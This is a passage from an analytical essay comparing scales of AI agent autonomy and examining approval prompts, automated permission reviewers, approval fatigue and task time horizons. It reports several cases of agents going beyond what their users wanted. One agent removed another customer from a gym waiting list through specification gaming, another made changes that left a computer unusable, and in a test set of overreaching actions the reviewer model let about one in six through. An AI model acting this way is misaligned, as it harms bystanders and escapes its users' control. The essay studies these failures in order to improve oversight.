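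The role names can also mislead, because the earlier scale by Morris and colleagues names the AI's role and the scale by Feng and colleagues names the user's. The AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3 on the Morris scale, while the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3 on the Feng scale.

### The model's control

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much of the program the model controls. They adapted their five levels from earlier work and gave each a line of pseudocode, which is a sketch of a program for people to read:

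| Level | What the model controls | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing that happens next | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` |
| Router | Which branch the program follows | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what details | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and what to do next | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` |
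| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which the model writes and the system runs | `create_code(user_request); execute()` |

A simple processor only displays the model's text. In a router, the model's output selects one of the paths that a programmer wrote, such as "refund request" or "other". With a tool call, the model also fills in the details, for example by naming `get_order` and supplying the number 4417. A multi-step agent runs in a loop, and the model's output determines whether there is another step. People have written every function that can run at these levels, but at the top level the model can write a new function that nobody at the shop has seen.

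The boundaries between levels are not always clear. Mitchell and colleagues say that at the tool-call level people still decide which functions run, but in their own pseudocode the model picks the tool. Still, the order of the levels is easy to follow, and a developer can usually place a system by reading its code.

### Four systems on both scales

The table below applies both scales to four systems, with the shop's employee as the user. The ratings were made for this comparison. In the code interpreter example, the employee uploads a spreadsheet of refunds and asks for the total. The model writes a short program that runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment with no internet access). The employee reads the answer and decides what to ask next.

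| System | User's role | Model's control |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted reply | Level 1, operator: the employee asks for the draft and does everything else | Simple processor, the lowest level |
| Refund workflow without a check on every payment | Level 4, approver: the employee sees only the requests that fail a test | Router, the second level |
| Sandboxed code interpreter | Level 1, operator: the employee directs every turn | Fully autonomous agent, the highest level |
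| Agent that asks before paying | Level 4, approver: the agent does the rest alone | Multi-step agent, the fourth level |

The two scales agree on the order of only two of the six possible pairs of systems. Both rank the drafted reply below the workflow and below the agent. They disagree about the interpreter, which ranks below the workflow and the agent by user's role but above them by model's control. The other two pairs, the drafted reply with the interpreter and the workflow with the agent, tie by user's role but not by model's control.

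Mitchell and colleagues write that their levels correspond to "decreasing input from a user" and to developers writing less of the code. These two trends go together in a typical progression from chat program to agent, but the interpreter and the refund workflow each show only one of them. Nobody at OpenAI or the shop wrote the program that the interpreter uses to add up the refunds, but the employee gives it more input than the workflow gets. The workflow can run all night with almost no user input, but it contains plenty of code written by developers.

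The control scale's high rating for the interpreter does reflect something that the user's role doesn't show. Suppose the model's program skips twelve £40 refunds because their order numbers are missing. The total is then £480 too low, and the employee won't notice without reading the code or checking the sum. By directing every turn, the employee controls which question the program answers but has much less control over how it answers.

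The workflow is hard to rate because its steps are fixed, so it hardly counts as an agent, and because its user isn't obvious. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which is arguably the customer who sends the email. The customer can't approve a payment, read the log or turn the workflow off, so none of the five roles fits. Even if the employee is treated as the user, level 4 doesn't distinguish an employee who approves every refund from one who handles only the requests that fail a test, because both count as approvers.

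### Code that stays within limits

The introduction to the paper by Mitchell and colleagues describes fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". A sandbox is surely a predefined constraint, so perhaps the interpreter doesn't belong at the top of the scale after all.

The phrase has two plausible meanings. It may refer to which programs can run, in which case the interpreter is still fully autonomous. It can run almost any program the model writes, whereas the shop's `pay_refund` function does one thing that a programmer defined. Or the phrase may refer to what the program can reach. The interpreter is then not fully autonomous, because code with no internet access can't email a customer or pay anyone.

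The paper supports both readings. Its table sets no condition about limits at the top level, and its discussion of security treats the ability to create and run new code as enough to make an agent fully autonomous. But Mitchell and colleagues also warn about "complete freedom" to create and execute code and the potential to override human control, which suggests they have in mind something much less confined than a program adding up a spreadsheet.

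If the sandbox does count as a limit, the interpreter fits best at the tool-call level, as a function such as `run_python` that takes the program as its argument. If the software lets the model read an error message, rewrite the program and try again, the interpreter becomes a multi-step agent. Either rating is more sensible than the top one. Both are still higher than the refund workflow's, so this only reduces the disagreement with the role scale.

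This reading also makes the top level hard to apply. Every agent has some limits, such as a time limit or the permissions of its account, so no agent would qualify if any limit were disqualifying. If only strong limits count, someone has to decide how strong, and the answer depends on what the code can reach, which the five levels don't measure. The phrase avoids an odd rating for the interpreter by adding this second question, which would be clearer on a separate scale.

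The same uncertainty affects claims about whether fully autonomous agents exist. Lassiter and Bent write that none are in operation yet. Feng and colleagues give two research systems as examples of their level 5: Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which carries out machine-learning research. They think such agents may be justified in closed environments whose effects can't reach the outside world. A strict sandbox is thus a reason to allow the top level on Feng and colleagues' scale, but on one reading of Lassiter and Bent's scale, it is a reason to deny that a system has reached the top level.

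### Levels borrowed from driving

Many scales for agents take their numbering from driving automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard known as J3016, has six levels. At level 0 the driver does all the driving. At level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the system does all the driving under stated conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A level 4 system can also stop safely on its own, so that person may sleep. Level 5 does the same on any road and in any conditions that an ordinary driver could manage.

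People who borrow SAE International's levels often leave out the warnings that come with them. SAE assigns a level to the feature in use, not to the car, so one car might have level 1 cruise control and level 4 parking. A higher level isn't necessarily better or more advanced. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is harder to build. A proper description therefore includes the conditions as well as the level. The standard also avoids the word "autonomous", partly because in law it means self-governing, and even the most advanced driving systems obey their users' commands.

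Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted these levels for AI agents in general. The refund workflow is closest to A.1. A system at A.2 can do a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take control. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but needs a person's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it needs oversight only outside certain circumstances, and at A.5 it needs none. The agent that asks before paying fits A.3 well. The drafted reply and the code interpreter are probably also near A.1, since each does one kind of task and the employee directs the rest.

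That leaves three very different systems close together, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate efficacy separately, from E.0 to E.5, by combining how much a system can change with whether its environment is simulated, physical or reachable only through people. A drafted reply affects the customer only through the employee. An approved £40 payment fits none of these environments well, because the money is real, the agent handles no physical object, and no person carries the payment to the customer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the efficacy ratings as initial guidance that needs refinement.

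Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, also starts from driving but focuses on when a machine should refuse an instruction. The examples for the six levels, from lowest to highest, are a factory arm that repeats fixed movements, a grammar checker, a robot vacuum cleaner, a surgical robot that calls a surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding, a warehouse robot that supervisors can override, and a digital agronomist that plans and manages a farm's crops without oversight. A guide dog that won't cross in front of a car shows disobedience at level 2. A kettle agent that refuses an order to refund £400 on a £40 kettle would be acting similarly. The user's role alone doesn't show whether an agent would refuse, because the employee may be an approver whether or not the agent can refuse.

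Even a grammar checker is hard to place. Mirsky puts it at level 1 because it changes nothing without the user's approval, but notes that such tools now often correct mistakes automatically. The level applies to one way of using the tool, much as a driving automation level applies to one feature of a car.

### How many agents run at once

All these scales were designed mainly for one system and its user. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) points out that programmers now often run many agents together, and that a single number can't express both how far they trust one agent and how many they can coordinate. Osmani uses "agency" for how far one agent may go without its user, and "orchestration" for the number of agents and how they work together. Agency is closer to what this comparison calls autonomy.

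A kettle shop could use one agent that pays refunds without asking, or forty agents that each handle a different complaint and wait for an employee's approval before paying. The shop trusts the single agent more, but the forty need more coordination. A single scale of autonomy has to rank one arrangement above the other, which would hide either the difference in trust or the difference in coordination, and the shop needs to know both.

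Osmani nevertheless offers a ladder of six levels. The first four go from suggestions to an agent that pursues a measurable goal. At level 4, several agents work in parallel, and at level 5, a manager agent assigns the work and a person handles exceptions. The forty cautious kettle agents would rank at level 4, above an unsupervised agent at level 3, even though each of them has less freedom. The ladder describes how programmers' habits have changed well enough, but the two separate measures are better for comparing risks.

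Osmani also warns against treating a high level of autonomy as a status symbol, because people then supervise agents less than their checks can justify. An agent may safely have more autonomy when making an easily reversed change to a payment system with strong tests than when updating documents whose correct content nobody has established.

### Measuring the help an agent needs

Published ratings of real products rest largely on what companies disclose. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 agents using public information and correspondence with developers, but only 23% of the companies had responded by publication. According to the AI Agent Index website, chat agents are at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents are at levels 4 to 5. Business agents are at levels 1 to 2 while people are designing them and levels 3 to 5 once they are running, so a product's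 level can change even if its model stays the same.

Raters can disagree even when their scales have similar levels. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, at level 2, where users can take over at any time. The index puts browser agents as a group at least two levels higher and notes that intervention during a task is limited. The products may have changed between the two ratings, but a rater who looks at which controls exist will often choose a different level from one who looks at how people normally use them.

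Feng and colleagues call their own test an assisted evaluation. A standby user, who can be a person or another AI, gives the agent more help in each round until it passes. The user records this help.

Suppose the kettle agent gets 100 old complaints for which the shop knows the right outcome. The pass mark is 80%, and the results, which are invented, look like this:

| Help available | Matching level | Complaints settled correctly |
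|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 60% |
| Approvals and rejections | 4 | 70% |
| Advice as well | 3 | 85% |

Rejecting a wrong refund gives the agent another chance, which is how it gains ten complaints in the second round. It passes only with advice, so its level is 3. If *s*(*k*) is the score with the help that level *k* allows, and *T* is the pass mark, then

level = the largest *k* for which *s*(*k*) ≥ *T*.

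The agent's level therefore depends heavily on the pass mark. At 70% the same agent would be at level 4, and at 60% it would be at level 5. Testing can also take a lot of work, since an agent at level 1 needs five rounds. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects. If the agent passes there and fails with less help, two rounds are enough.

One objection is that this measures how capable the agent is, whereas Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a matter of design, separate from capability. If the shop installed a better model, the score without help might rise from 60% to 82%, and the level would rise from 3 to 5, even though nobody had changed when the agent consults the employee.

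They have a partial answer. The test is supposed to count the help that the agent requests, so it does detect the design of agents that must ask. Suppose the shop's software holds every payment until an employee approves it. In the first round nobody does, so the agent fails every complaint that calls for a refund, however good its model is. With approvals it can pass, which puts it at level 4. A better model wouldn't raise it to level 5 unless refunds were so rare that it could pass without paying any.

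The rating works much less well for agents that can act without asking. An agent that never consults anyone might get 40 complaints in 100 wrong and fail the first round. If it can receive advice, a tester might raise its score to 85% and put it at level 3. If it can't, its score stays at 60% and it gets no level. A careful agent that seeks advice could also be rated level 3, and neither result shows the shop that this agent will make wrong payments without asking.

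The objection is therefore mostly right. The test measures the least help an agent needs to meet a chosen standard, which is useful to a shop deciding how closely to supervise it. To learn how the agent is likely to behave, the shop would also need a record of the actions the agent took without asking.

Another option is to read the agent's code, which Feng and colleagues accept as a low-effort first check, though they say it can't capture how an agent and its user interact. Whether it can depends on whether ordinary code or the model decides when to ask the user. If ordinary code stops every payment until someone approves it, reading that code is better evidence than 100 test runs. But when the model decides, only test runs will show what it does.

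SAE International avoids the problem by having manufacturers assign levels according to their design. It says that no complete set of tests could verify a level. A level 5 feature doesn't drop to level 4 because it can't handle one road, and a level 3 user who falls asleep is still expected to take over. This keeps design separate from performance, but buyers have to rely on the manufacturer's claim.

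### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest autonomy certificates, which would let buyers rely on an outside body instead of the developer's word. Each certificate would be a digital document that applies only to an agent with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. A government agency, nonprofit or company could issue the certificate, and other developers and agents could read it before working with the agent.

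To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, in which developers argue that a system is safe for a stated use. An outside body would then run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes.

Assisted evaluation is again too weak, on its own, to justify the words "no higher." The careless kettle agent could be rated level 3 because it needs advice, even though nothing stops it from acting alone. A certificate based on that rating would be dangerously reassuring, so the issuer would have to check that the agent actually consults someone before important actions, including when it is confident and wrong.

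Certificates might also help developers combine agents. In a group of only level 1 agents, each would wait for instructions. A group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to correct it. But a lower level doesn't guarantee a lower risk. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that needs a simple approval to earn money poses similar risks to one that can earn it alone, if the user will readily give that approval.

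A new tool, a different model, rewritten prompts or a new environment could void an agent's certificate. For example, moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard might let the user and agent divide the work in new ways. The developer would then have to resubmit the agent, though the check could be quicker after a small change.

This might be manageable for the kettle agent, which has four tools and one job. It would be harder for one of OpenAI's dots, which can connect to thousands of apps. If each new connection counted as a new tool, its user could void the certificate just by connecting another app. An issuer could certify a range of permitted tools in advance, but would then have to show that the agent stays within its level with any combination of them.

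## Approval and supervision in everyday use

Even if an outside body certified the kettle agent's highest level of autonomy, the shop could run it at a lower one and change the level at any time from a menu. If the owner tells ChatGPT to stop asking before it sends email, the system gains autonomy even though its model, plugins and instructions stay the same. The remaining supervision depends on how carefully people review the requests they still get, since under the same setting one employee may read each request and another may click "Allow" while talking on the phone.

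### What a permission setting changes

ChatGPT has up to four settings for a connected app. The table shows how each setting, as OpenAI defines it, would work at the kettle shop if the shop had a plugin for its payment provider.

| Setting | Looking up order 4417 | Emailing the customer | Paying £40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Goes ahead | Asks | Asks |
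| Allow low-risk actions | Probably goes ahead | Probably asks or refuses | Probably asks or refuses |
| Allow all actions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

The "low-risk" row is a best guess. OpenAI lists emails and payments among the actions that may need extra review, but its software assesses each action individually and may block one without requesting approval.

This menu puts the user close to Feng and colleagues' approver level. Choosing "Allow all actions" removes the request for approval, which moves the user closer to being an observer.

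The settings change ChatGPT's autonomy but not its agency, because none of them changes what it can reach. OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* explains that a new setting only changes when ChatGPT asks before using access the app already has. If two employees each connect an account that can refund any order, and one picks "Always ask" while the other picks "Allow all actions", both have given ChatGPT the same power to pay refunds. To take that power away, they would have to disconnect the app or connect an account with fewer rights.

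A user can also set permissions separately for each account, so the shop could let ChatGPT edit the stock spreadsheet freely but require it to ask before using the mailbox. The standard account-wide menu omits "Allow all actions", which OpenAI offers only for some individual apps and accounts, with a warning about elevated risk. For administrators of company workspaces, OpenAI's *Admin controls security and compliance for plugins and apps* lists a different set of possible options: "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask".

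With these options, it is mostly OpenAI's software that classifies actions as "low-risk" or "important". The middle options on the menu are therefore already a form of automated review, in which a program filters the requests a person sees.

Some users want fewer approval requests. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes keeping a list of software tasks up to date through ChatGPT. "I approve these requests every time", the user writes, and asks for options such as allowing one specific action, or allowing bulk updates for the next 30 minutes. The request is sensible, and a permission limited to one database would be much narrower than "Allow all actions". But if the user approves every request, the approval step has never stopped an action, and one post isn't enough to establish how common that is.

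### How programmers supervise Claude Code

Much better data exist for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which writes and runs code on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) examined how users exercised that control in late 2025 and early 2026.

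The researchers used two sources because neither was enough alone. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the researchers could follow its sessions from start to finish, but nearly all of that work is programming. For variety, they also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which thousands of customers run their own agents. Anthropic can't reliably tell which of those calls belong together, so the researchers had to judge each one separately.

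Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users supervise the agent. In its account, new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the data are also consistent with other explanations, some of which Anthropic raises itself. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction however the agent is supervised. The product also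 required approval by default, so every new user started with that setting, whether or not they wanted it.

The heavy users may also be unusual. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in mid-February had averaged about five a day. Some of the difference between 20% and 40% may exist because committed programmers behave differently from casual ones, not because typical users change over time.

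An interruption shows that the user was paying attention. In the other 91% of turns, the user may have been watching closely and found nothing wrong, or may not have been watching at all. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most interruptions do not look like attempts to avert a disaster.

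Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of these cases and to get approval or confirmation before acting in 11%. It stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude therefore initiated some of the supervision in these sessions. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments, and the number of stops doesn't show whether it does.

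The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed during the study. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the end of September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, making the group more varied, and partly because people returned to more tightly defined work after the holidays.

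Jellyfish, a company that measures software teams' productivity, found a similar distribution in its customers' use of Claude Code. In Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, the median session lasts one minute and the 99.9th percentile is 94 minutes. In 83% of the longest turns, a person was active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. Much of this difference comes from the definition of a turn and doesn't show that supervision collapsed. Jellyfish ends a turn whenever the user does something, so a turn can only get long if the user stays away. Long turns don't always involve much work either. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish.

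### A million tool calls, graded by Claude

The most reassuring figures in the February study come from its sample from the public API. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

Anthropic's figures for human involvement come from Claude's classifications, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data. Claude classified each call from its context, and the researchers checked the results against internal data where they could. When Claude classified a call as having no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes marked a human as involved when none was. Anthropic therefore treats the figures as upper bounds. They could also be too low, since a customer's staff may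 review an agent's work later in software Anthropic can't see.

Claude also scored calls from 1 to 10 for risk, and some of the scores look strange. A group of calls that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2, half the score of a group that retrieved patients' medical records. Many of the trades may have been simulations, but Anthropic has no way to tell. It advises using the scores only to compare actions with one another.

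The kettle shop would also be unwise to assume that only 0.8% of its agent's actions will be irreversible. Nearly half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where agents make long runs of small, easily reversed edits and each edit counts as a call. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer. When the kettle agent dealt with order 4417, one of its four tool calls was an email, so 25% of its calls were irreversible. Even in the sample, 0.8% comes to about 8,000 actions.

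The overall share of 73% also obscures a difference between simple and complex tasks. A human appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, where a mistake would be hardest to find. One reason is that nobody wants to approve 300 steps one by one. Another may be that experienced users, who grant more freedom anyway, bring the harder tasks.

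### When approval becomes a habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls one cause of this "approval fatigue". People who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. At the time of that article, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

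People can approve nearly every request and still be careful. If one request in a hundred were bad, a perfectly attentive user would approve the other 99. The test of their care is whether they refuse the bad requests.

A more telling comparison is with the plans Claude Code can present before it starts work, 39% of which users rejected. So the same people do object when the question seems worth their time. But a programmer may reject a plan because there is a neater way to do the job, which is weak evidence that the same programmer would notice a dangerous command.

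Anthropic tested whether people stop dangerous commands when asked for permission. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers stopped 143 of them, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

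Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the check had allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the 937 stopped by the check alone. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, a lower rate than for the other commands, perhaps because these were harder to recognise.

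Testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas the check's rate stayed the same. Of the experiment's results, this decline best fits the word "fatigue", since testers who just couldn't read the commands would have done equally badly throughout.

For the kettle shop, this upsets an earlier sum. The estimate for the refund workflow assumed that an employee who checks every refund spots every mistake. Suppose instead that the employee reads *N* emails, that *W* of them would lead to a wrong payment of *V* pounds, and that the employee catches a share *q* of those. The check then pays for itself only if reading one email costs less than

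*qWV* / *N*.

In that invented example, *N* was 113, *W* was 18 and *V* was 40. A perfect reader has a *q* of 1, which gives the earlier limit of £6.37. At the testers' 13.6% the limit falls to about 87p, and at 5% to about 32p. An employee reading a customer's email may well do better than a tester reading a computer command, since the email is in ordinary English and the shop's own money is at stake. But the shop would have to measure *q*, for instance by mixing in a few false refund requests, before it could count the employee as a safeguard.

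### Handing approval to software

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code replaces the user's approval with review by a separate model. This model checks Claude's actions before they run and is meant to block those that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

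From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through the API or other companies' clouds still had to turn auto mode on, though Anthropic planned to change their default as well. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on the same three plans in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

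The change raises autonomy as this comparison defines it, because the user is less involved. It may also reduce harm, because many users had already stopped reading every request. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told Claude not to ask again about running commands. For these users, an automated reviewer would add a check, if they chose to use it.

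Readers have reason to be suspicious of the evidence, since Anthropic tested its own product and stood to gain from the result. It reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, and an agent that doesn't stop to ask for approval is easier to sell. The vendor recorded the testers' clicks, but an independent replication would be very useful.

Another problem is that the testers weren't working on their own projects. They had nothing to lose if a database was ruined, and people probably read more carefully when the files are theirs. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have made them more alert. Getting from 13.6% to 89% would take a very large correction. A smaller claim, that habitual approval misses most dangerous commands, seems fairly safe.

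A high catch rate would also mean little if the check constantly blocked ordinary work, since a program that blocks every command will block all the dangerous ones. The August article gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment. Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, which is a tolerable rate.

That earlier version was also tested on a harder set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The check let through 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. When the owner of the kettle shop says "yes, just pay these", it is similarly unclear which actions the owner has approved.

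Some evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Nobody assigned users to a mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

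Less evidence supports the October step from programming to other apps. The note announcing that step in the August article describes the article's data as specific to Claude Code. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, and an automated check can recognise a command that deletes one. Whether an email promises a customer the wrong refund depends on the shop's policy and what happened with the order, so a check that does well on commands may do much worse on such emails.

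Anthropic still recommends that people personally review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems, meaning those that customers rely on. This recommendation is compatible with an experiment in which people missed six dangerous commands out of seven, provided that people review seldom and carefully. Anthropic wrote in its earlier article that switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who really does examine every action.

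A person who approves nearly everything after a glance isn't really supervising, and a company that lists "human approval" among its safeguards may be relying on a check that stops only one bad action in seven. Approval may still be useful, since the figures for plans suggest that people engage with a question when it comes up rarely and leaves them something to decide. The kettle shop might do best to let software approve routine lookups and ask the owner only about unusual refunds, such as a second claim on the same order. The owner might also know things that aren't in the records, for example that the customer phoned yesterday to say the kettle was fine after all.

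### Autonomy granted and work finished alone

Anthropic also concluded from the February study that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it called a "deployment overhang". It mainly compared its usage data with tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

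METR's measure needs some care. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often each model succeeds at them. It then fits a curve that can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*],

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon for 80% success is always shorter. If *β* were 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of only 10.

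METR stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works without help. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If Claude were seven times as fast, it would finish a task that takes a person five hours in about 43 minutes, and the gap between METR's figure and the longest turns would disappear. Anthropic concedes that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but this weakens the case for an overhang more than Anthropic allows for in its conclusion.

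A better argument comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Intervening less evidently didn't ruin the work, but it may not have improved it either, since the models got better during those months and better models need less help.

Horizons have grown a great deal since. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours. The range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the model. METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information,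 reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of one 40-hour week could therefore be anything from about 17 to 92 hours.

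METR's new tests also included work that calls for judgment, and the models did poorly on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and that its staff considered none of them useful. The tasks behind the long time horizons have clear instructions and results that a program can check, but much office work has neither.

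Companies' records of their own work give a lower estimate of what agents finish alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports, from earlier OpenAI data, that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

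Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated in METR's style, from models' scores on a general capability index, were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data. The ratio is this large partly because the tasks differ. METR's are self-contained, while a researcher's task may depend on a conversation from last month. The tasks an employer needs done are more like the researcher's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, none met its standard for employees.

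Claims of an overhang are therefore too general. People probably restrict agents more than they need to on well-specified programming tasks with automated tests. On messier work, a user who switches off every approval prompt may be granting more autonomy than the agent can use well.

For many decisions about approval, the model's horizon hardly matters. An employee would take a few minutes to look up order 4417, read the returns policy and pay £40, which is well within the horizon of any recent model. The shop requires approval because a wrong payment costs it £40, whatever the model's horizon.

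## Errors that become actions and the case against full autonomy

Suppose the model misreads the price of the kettle and writes "£400" instead of "£40". If this is in a draft, the employee deletes the extra zero. If it is in a call to `pay_refund` and nothing checks the amount, the shop pays out £400 and has to ask a stranger to return £360. The model would get the same score on any accuracy test in both cases, but the error costs more in the second because the model is connected to the payment provider.

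Connecting an agent to other software can also harm people who never used the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government agency that advises on cyber security, describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while making a gym booking and could not reverse the removal. The directorate treats this as specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its objective but in a way its user did not intend. A chat program might have suggested removing the customer, but it could not have changed the waiting list itself.

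*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 case in which an agent with access to someone's computer made unintended changes that left the machine unusable. People have also ruined computers by following bad advice, but they have to type each command themselves, and many would stop at the first alarming message.

### How small errors add up

The refund workflow had an error rate, but its model made only one judgement per email. An agent makes a new one in every round of its loop. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, then

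chance that every step succeeds = *p*ⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of completing 20 steps without an error. About one run in three therefore contains at least one error. By 35 steps, an error is more likely than not. To get all 20 steps right 95% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.7% per step, reducing its errors from one step in 50 to about one in 390.

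Real agents don't follow this formula closely, partly because they can repair their own mistakes. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, describe an agent that set up an email service over several hours by researching providers, finding its own wrong assumptions and trying again. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its errors before they matter, the chance of a clean result becomes

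[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ.

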